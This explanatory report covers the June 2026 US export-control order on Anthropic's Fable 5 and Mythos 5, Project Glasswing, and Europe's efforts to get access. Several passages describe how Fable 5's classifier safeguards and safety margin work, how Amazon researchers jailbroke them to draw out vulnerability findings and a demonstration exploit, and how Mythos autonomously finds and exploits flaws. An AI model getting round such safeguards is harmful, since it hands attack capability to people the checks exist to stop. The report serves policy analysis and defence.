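# The US blocks on vulnerability-finding AI models in June 2026 and the EU action plan that followed

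## AI models that find software vulnerabilities, and Europe's access to them before June 2026

In June 2026 the United States government intervened twice in the release of AI models that are unusually good at finding flaws in software. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it lifted the order on 30 June. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners from 26 June to 9 July. On 7 July the European Commission presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which includes a promise of guidance on how European organisations can obtain such models and what the EU should do if they are withdrawn.

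The link between the American blocks and the European plan is less obvious than their dates suggest. In *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, Bertuzzi considered the plan alongside the American controls and read it as a sign of Europe's dependence. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a broader complaint that the strongest capabilities come mainly from outside the EU and that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often decide who gets them. That complaint predates the blocks. European bank supervisors and EU officials had sought access to an earlier Anthropic model since April, with little success.

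### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended, such as crash, leak data or obey an intruder's commands. An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for taking advantage of the mistake. A patch is corrected code that the program's maintainers release to fix it.

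A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Once the flaw is public and a patch exists, it becomes an N-day, which attackers can still exploit on machines running the old version. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call the period when some machines remain unpatched the patch gap. They consider N-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the mistake was.

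One example is a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that many firewalls run on. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver can report which stretches of data have arrived, so that the sender repeats only the missing ones. OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps. Its code checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible but didn't check the start, which was harmless in ordinary traffic. However, the program compared two positions by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign of the result. If an attacker gave a start about two billion positions away, the subtraction overflowed and the sign came out wrong. The program then treated the stretch as starting both before the gap and after everything received so far. It deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. Anyone who could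 connect to the machine could crash it this way repeatedly.

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a software bug that had existed for 27 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the bug in the detail that a maintainer needs to repair it, which is also the detail an attacker needs. Testers often build a small exploit to confirm that a flaw is real, so repair work can also involve writing an attack. This is why the same model can help both defenders and attackers. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview for hacking; the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

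Whether defenders or attackers gain more depends heavily on who gets the model first. Carlini and colleagues compare these models to fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random input until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but fuzzing is now a standard part of defence. The researchers argue that language models should also become a standard part of defence in the long run, but that attackers could come out ahead in the short run if AI companies release the models carelessly. Their remedy was to give a chosen group of defenders a head start. The argument is reasonable, but it implies that defenders outside the group start late.

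### What Mythos Preview could do in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model that also writes prose and ordinary software, so "vulnerability-finding" describes only one of its abilities. Anthropic's launch text, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

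Researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain something interesting, and many copies of the model then worked through the files in that order. Each copy read the code for possible vulnerabilities, ran the program to test any it suspected, and wrote a report with a demonstration exploit for those it confirmed. A final copy filtered out reports that were correct but trivial. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen more findings.

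Anthropic was worried about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws as well as find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building exploits as a main reason for holding it back from general release. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same exercise. Anthropic also tests models on about a thousand open-source projects, grading the worst crash a model can cause from one to five, where five means full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached no higher than grade three, and did so only once, while Mythos Preview reached grade five on ten separate, fully patched targets. Engineers with no security training could ask Mythos Preview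 in the evening for a way to run code on someone else's machine and find a complete exploit in the morning.

These are the developer's own figures, and in April outsiders could check few of them. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest and published cryptographic fingerprints, which would later let anyone confirm that the company had held a given report on that date. Anthropic also paid outside contractors to review 198 of the reports, and in 89% of cases they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had. Further evidence came from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Its scan with Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in one version of the browser, and its scan with Mythos led to fixes for 271 in a later version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. Bobby Holley, Firefox's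 chief technology officer, said that in 2025 a single such bug in such a well-defended program would have been a red alert.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, tested Claude Mythos Preview on exercises that involve breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden marker. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

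AISI acknowledged that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that the model started with access to the network. The result supports the claim that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks, but AISI drew no conclusion about well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the test showed little about its ability to attack the industrial part. By December 2026, two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off had taken over a better-secured simulated network with no deliberately planted way in, succeeding in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

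### Project Glasswing and the White House's objection

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, and did not put the model on sale. The eleven named partners are all American: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not publish a list of their names. It promised up to $100 million in free usage.

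Anthropic chose these members because they maintain a very large share of the systems that attackers worldwide can target, so a flaw repaired at Microsoft or in Linux protects users in Lisbon as well as in Seattle. A European bank or ministry is a weak candidate by that standard because it mostly runs software written by others. JPMorganChase was an exception, and European supervisors noticed it. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply through a separate scheme, but Anthropic described no way for anyone else to apply at launch.

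On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. An administration official confirmed this that night, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The plan would have added about 70 companies for a total of roughly 120, and the objections concerned security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the objection about capacity, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and added that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in others. The two sides had only recently begun to repair a quarrel over Anthropic's refusal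 to let the military use its models without conditions, according to the AFP report in The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 new organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement, credits several weeks of close work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, but does not explain how the disagreement ended. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries that had little representation before, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and each had a codebase where a successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.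 It again published no names, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the new members are European.

Anthropic presented the arrangement as temporary. It expected other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools. In October 2026 it announced that Glasswing's members would move into one tier of a larger verification programme, to which security teams can apply. In spring 2026, a European organisation that wanted the model had to persuade Anthropic to grant access, and after 29 April it had reason to think it had to persuade the US government as well.

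### European requests for access, April to June

Bank supervisors reacted first. Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026) reports that a source told Reuters in mid-April that the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest lenders, was gathering information on Mythos to question banks about their defences. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, told a conference in Rome that "all relevant institutions should have access" to Mythos, to avoid distorting competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

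His colleague Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, made the security case a week later in an interview reported by Reuters in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (Canepa, 2026). Theurer said German banks knew about the threat but needed the model to test which of their weaknesses it would find. He wanted the Commission and European governments to officially ask the company, "or rather the United States", for access. The interview appeared on 29 April, the day the White House's opposition became public. Unnamed sources had also told Reuters that Anthropic would soon give European banks access.

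Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said that Commission representatives had already met Anthropic and received a technical briefing, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. The Commission was looking for a way to let European banks and companies test their resilience with the model. None of the euro area's finance ministers could use the model when they prepared to discuss it, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*. On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, who heads the Commission's AI Office, told a European Parliament committee that her office had held discussions with Anthropic but still had no access. That same week Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the Parliament and officials of ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, reportedly because the invitation had come at short notice. LaCasse's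 *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes both Sioli's statement and the declined meeting.

The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, warned in response that from August it would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos. He was referring to the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which gave the Commission enforcement powers over the makers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, still three months away in May. The Act lets the Commission request access to a model to evaluate it, but does not entitle banks or hospitals to use the model to scan their own systems, which is what the Bundesbank was asking for.

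George Osborne, the former British finance minister who was OpenAI's lead executive in the talks, wrote to the Commission offering access to a new OpenAI model with similar abilities. He said the company had also started contacting member states. By mid-May, OpenAI was offering European authorities the kind of access that another American company was withholding, and neither company had a European competitor.

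The officials closest to the matter differed in emphasis on how much the lack of Mythos harmed European defenders. In an interview of 13 May, published by the ECB as *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, called the model a "game-changer" and confirmed that euro area banks still did not have the access that Reuters had reported was coming "soon". He said that this was no excuse for inaction. Banks should hunt for weaknesses with the AI tools they had, and immediately patch the minor flaws that they used to leave for the next routine update, because Mythos could combine small flaws into a serious attack. Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament's committee that companies were already patching their systems successfully with less sophisticated models, and that the new ones were not "security's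 doomsday". Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, asked the committee's members not to forget the basics while they looked at new models.

AISI's tests lend some support to that view, since the model succeeded against a poorly defended network and AISI itself advised installing updates and controlling access properly. Mozilla's experience is evidence against it. The best available public model had already found 22 flaws in Firefox when Mythos found 271 in a later version. This was not a controlled comparison, but the difference between versions is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A European software maker without Mythos could still do a good deal to improve its security, but it could not find flaws on the scale that Mozilla did.

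Supervisors also tried to learn second-hand from banks that had access. Elderson suggested that European banks watch how those banks' priorities were shifting. Later in May the ECB called lenders to a session where Elderson wanted American institutions to share what they had learned from their tests, according to Yellow's *ECB Summons 111 Eurozone Banks Over Claude Mythos Cyber Risks*.

Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May, and over the following weekend the company told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing. ENISA would be the first EU body to get the model, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. The two sides still had to agree on terms. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quotes a source close to the talks who said that a framework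 for "secure access" had to come first. One open question was how far Anthropic would be able to see into EU systems once European bodies used its model on them, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cites the Financial Times. An ENISA official confirmed at the time that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

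On 9 June Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview at the top of its range with Mythos 5, again for selected partners only, and the American order followed three days later. ENISA was still not among those partners. Bertuzzi wrote in July that the agency had by then gained restricted access through Glasswing, but the Commission's later account makes this doubtful. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reported that a spokesperson confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5. The agency had already obtained OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the wait to months of negotiation and notes that ENISA still lacked the newer version 5.1. The order was in force for 18 days of those three months, so it can explain only part of the delay.

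### What an export control is

Until 12 June, Anthropic decided whether to grant European requests for access, regardless of what the White House said in private. An export control moves that decision to the government. It is a legal rule that bars anyone from passing a given technology to a foreign country or foreign national without a government licence, which the government may refuse or grant with conditions. States have long applied such rules to weapons and to goods with both civilian and military uses, such as precision machine tools and advanced computer chips.

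American export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods. If a laboratory in California shows controlled designs to an engineer who is a citizen of another country, the engineer can take that knowledge home or pass it on. US law therefore treats the disclosure as an export to the engineer's own country as soon as it happens, wherever it happens. This is called a "deemed export". The rule depends on the recipient's status, so an American company can need a licence before it shares controlled work with its own foreign staff. Foreigners with permanent residence in the United States are ordinarily exempt.

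A hosted AI model does not fit this scheme well, because the user sends questions and receives answers over the internet while the model stays on a server that may be in Virginia. The June order nonetheless required Anthropic to restrict access by nationality. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", so it applied to a French programmer working in San Francisco as well as to a bank in Frankfurt.

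## The US export control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which has many more, went on sale to the public. Its most important safeguard is a set of classifiers, small AI systems that monitor each exchange and stop the model from answering when a request looks like a hacking attempt. The chatbot then passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

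Classifiers make mistakes, and a jailbreak is a technique for getting past a classifier. Anthropic tried to limit the harm from jailbreaks by making the classifiers block many requests that are probably innocent, so that someone who gets slightly past them should reach only harmless material. The company calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which stay inside the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of such behaviours.

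At launch, Anthropic warned that probably no model could resist every jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection.

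### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week, found a jailbreak and told Anthropic about it. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials on another subject. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this account to two sources familiar with Amazon. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

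On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 pm Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not describe further. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could produce the same results, and it left the models running. President Trump approved the restrictions, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

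The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It barred the company from giving either model to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, without a licence. By about 10 pm Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone.

The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A billing address does not reveal citizenship, and many requests come from other companies' software rather than from a logged-in person. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a business could break the rule if an internal tool or automated agent passed a foreign employee's request to one of the models. Anthropic would have had to know who was behind each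 request at thousands of customers. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can send one privately, without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. Commerce has regularly used these letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

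"Until further notice," Lutnick wrote, "you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models, including deemed exports. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for failure to comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

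Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS enforces under that act, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

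Neither ground fits the order easily. The regulation applies to listed countries, but the order applied worldwide. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

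It is harder to say whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Giving the weights to a foreigner would be a release of technology in the ordinary sense, but users of Fable 5 never receive them because the model stays on the server. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software over the internet is not an export if no underlying technology or source code changes hands, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.

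One of the government's two main arguments is that access to a model might eventually give away the technology, because a foreign laboratory could ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rules already exempt a comparable case. Giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program does not count as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously work out the source code from it.

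The law professor Alan Rozenshtein makes the other argument. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack might qualify. This argument would avoid the problem of access, since the user does receive the answer. But most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. Rozenshtein therefore argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a ban on all foreign use depends on showing that Anthropic's filters could not keep the dangerous answers out, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

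Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, which could draw on the letter's text, concludes that the legal backing is "novel and uncertain". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also questioned the procedure. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, they asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice steps that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no review by other departments and that an is-informed letter did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce could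 therefore impose the licence requirement alone, although the State, Defense and Energy departments would have reviewed applications to export under it.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on the order, so BIS can use the same reading of the law again until a judge or Congress rejects it.

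### The dispute over the Amazon report

Lutnick gave no reason for the order in the letter. The explanations come from officials who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously, from posts by White House adviser David Sacks, and from Kessler's later testimony.

Most of these accounts start with the Amazon report. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Sacks said the result gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the underlying model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

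Anthropic, however, said on the night of the order that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It then tested a wider set of models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor, saying it had reached routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

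If that is right, the order could not stop attackers from doing what the jailbreak allowed, because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale and the US government cannot shut down Chinese models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents of the Amazon report, and that defenders need every AI model to be able to do this kind of work. Anthropic had given her the report, but she was the only outside expert to comment publicly after reading it.

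The comparison shows only that Fable 5 found nothing special in the code that Amazon tested. It leaves open how much more the same technique could have drawn out of Fable 5 on a harder target, where a weaker model would have failed. Officials seem to have had this in mind. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they fell below the level that Mythos had set. On that view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can find a simple flaw, because it has no Mythos-level abilities behind its safeguards. Anthropic counters that the technique exposed none of those abilities. The government published no evidence to the contrary, and Amazon did not publish its report.

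Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the Commerce Department. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI might still have thought the remaining risk was too high, but it hasn't made public anything that would support the order.

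### Anthropic's conduct, China and classified systems

Officials also blamed Anthropic's response to the warning. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's first position was that "this is not a real issue". Sources close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything and said it had received no details to work from.

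These versions can be reconciled. Anthropic thought the finding was trivial, said so, and kept selling the model while it argued. Officials had just heard a warning from one of the company's largest investors, so they could well have taken Anthropic's response as a refusal.

Trust was already low because of an earlier dispute about who could use Mythos. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get the model, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports that Wired named the firm as SK Telecom, whose parent group has large business interests in China. SK Telecom denied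 the links, and Anthropic cut off its access when the White House asked. The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this episode, a couple of weeks before the order. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

The day after the shutdown, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported, citing one unnamed person, that suspicions about a China-linked group's use of Mythos were part of the reason for the order. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access during the talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

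Still, the concern about China explains some features of the order that the Amazon report does not. Amazon had bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic protected it by choosing which partners could use it. Doubts about those partners were therefore a new reason to withdraw Mythos 5 from them, while a jailbreak of Fable 5 was not. The regulation that Lutnick cited also concerns technology that ends up with foreign military intelligence, and his later letters mentioned "diversion risks", the usual term for the risk that goods reach the wrong buyer. This does not prove the motive, because Lutnick also needed a legal ground that allowed immediate action.

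On the day of Jassy's call, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, an unnamed official later told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified some vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours during a joint test with intelligence agencies. The official said this did not mean that Mythos had exploited them in that time.

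The test may have influenced the order. On the first night, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were hardened, which could take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). If agencies had just learned that their networks contained flaws a Mythos-class model could find, even a small chance that a hostile service could unlock Fable 5 would have alarmed them. This would also explain why officials cared so little that other models could repeat Amazon's results. However, Lutnick did not mention hardening when he withdrew the controls, and no official has said publicly that the repairs were finished by then.

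Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation. Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, while Sacks denied any connection. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness on national security. The quick settlement is some evidence against retaliation, because a government that wanted to cripple Anthropic could have kept the licence requirement in place for months.

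The Amazon report is the best-documented trigger, because both sides agree that it started Friday's talks. Worries about foreign partners and government networks probably made officials more willing to act on it, but the evidence for those worries comes mostly from anonymous sources.

### The partial return and the settlement

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday, 14 June. The talks had stalled by Tuesday but resumed, and co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, for organisations named in an annex. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that safeguards against diversion were now adequate, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited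 return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

The more dangerous version came back first. That makes sense if the government mainly cared about who had the model, because Commerce could check a hundred names but not the general public.

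Lutnick ended the order on 30 June. He wrote that BIS had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models and that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". The notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, removed the licence requirement for exports, re-exports, transfers within a country and deemed exports of both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to the approved American organisations. Even with the order withdrawn, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to restore Mythos 5 to other partners in the US and abroad.

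Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says it stops that technique in more than 99% of cases, a figure that does not cover jailbreaks in general. But the classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8.

According to Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so the repair keeps Fable 5 from doing something the replacement can do anyway. The repair may still have value if the technique could have gotten more out of Fable 5 on other code. But it's hard to believe one classifier would have satisfied officials who thought Amazon had unlocked a cyber weapon, especially when Anthropic kept telling them that more jailbreaks would follow. Either the officials had come to see the danger as smaller, or they cared more about the promises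 that came with the classifier.

Anthropic made four commitments. It will give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before broad release. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share its threat reports before publishing them. It will assign teams and computing capacity to joint security research. It will work with the government and other companies towards a common, voluntary standard for testing and securing the most advanced models.

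Lutnick's letter described the agreement in similar terms. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. The company had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so part of the agreement expanded an existing arrangement. The voluntary scheme that Trump had set up by executive order on 2 June also centred on early access.

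Anthropic also began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure because weaker models got the same results. Such a scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about on 12 June, but it would not have settled the dispute by itself, because they disagreed about the facts that would go into the score.

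### Whether the order fitted the risk

The government had reasons to act quickly. Amazon, which knew Anthropic's technology well, had warned officials about a model that had been public for two days, and they had recently seen what Mythos could find in their own networks. They could not fully test Amazon's claim in an afternoon. If they waited and Amazon was right, a hostile intelligence service might use the time to prepare attacks, and no later order could undo that. A mistaken order would deprive customers of a new product for a few weeks, and they could go back to the model they had used before.

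Anthropic had encouraged officials to think this way by saying publicly in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a government will eventually believe you "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release". Voluntary arrangements may also need some threat behind them. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order.

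These points support a pause while experts examined the report more than they support a worldwide ban by nationality. A jailbreak is dangerous in the hands of anyone who wants to attack a computer, including American criminals. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationalities, the order would have let an American extortionist keep using Fable 5 while denying it to a French hospital's security team. It would also have locked out Anthropic's foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein pointed out that the company might have needed some of them to repair the flaw. A nationality rule makes more sense as protection against Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic already barred use from China and had removed the one partner that officials objected to.

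The order also hurt security. More than 100 cybersecurity executives and experts, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the administration to lift it. They argued that Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", so withdrawing them hurt defenders more than adversaries. The claim that they are "not uniquely good" is doubtful for Mythos 5, because Mozilla's results and AISI's tests in the spring had shown a large lead over earlier models. But if Mythos 5 was that much better, defenders also lost more during the two weeks without it, so its lead does not clearly help the government's case.

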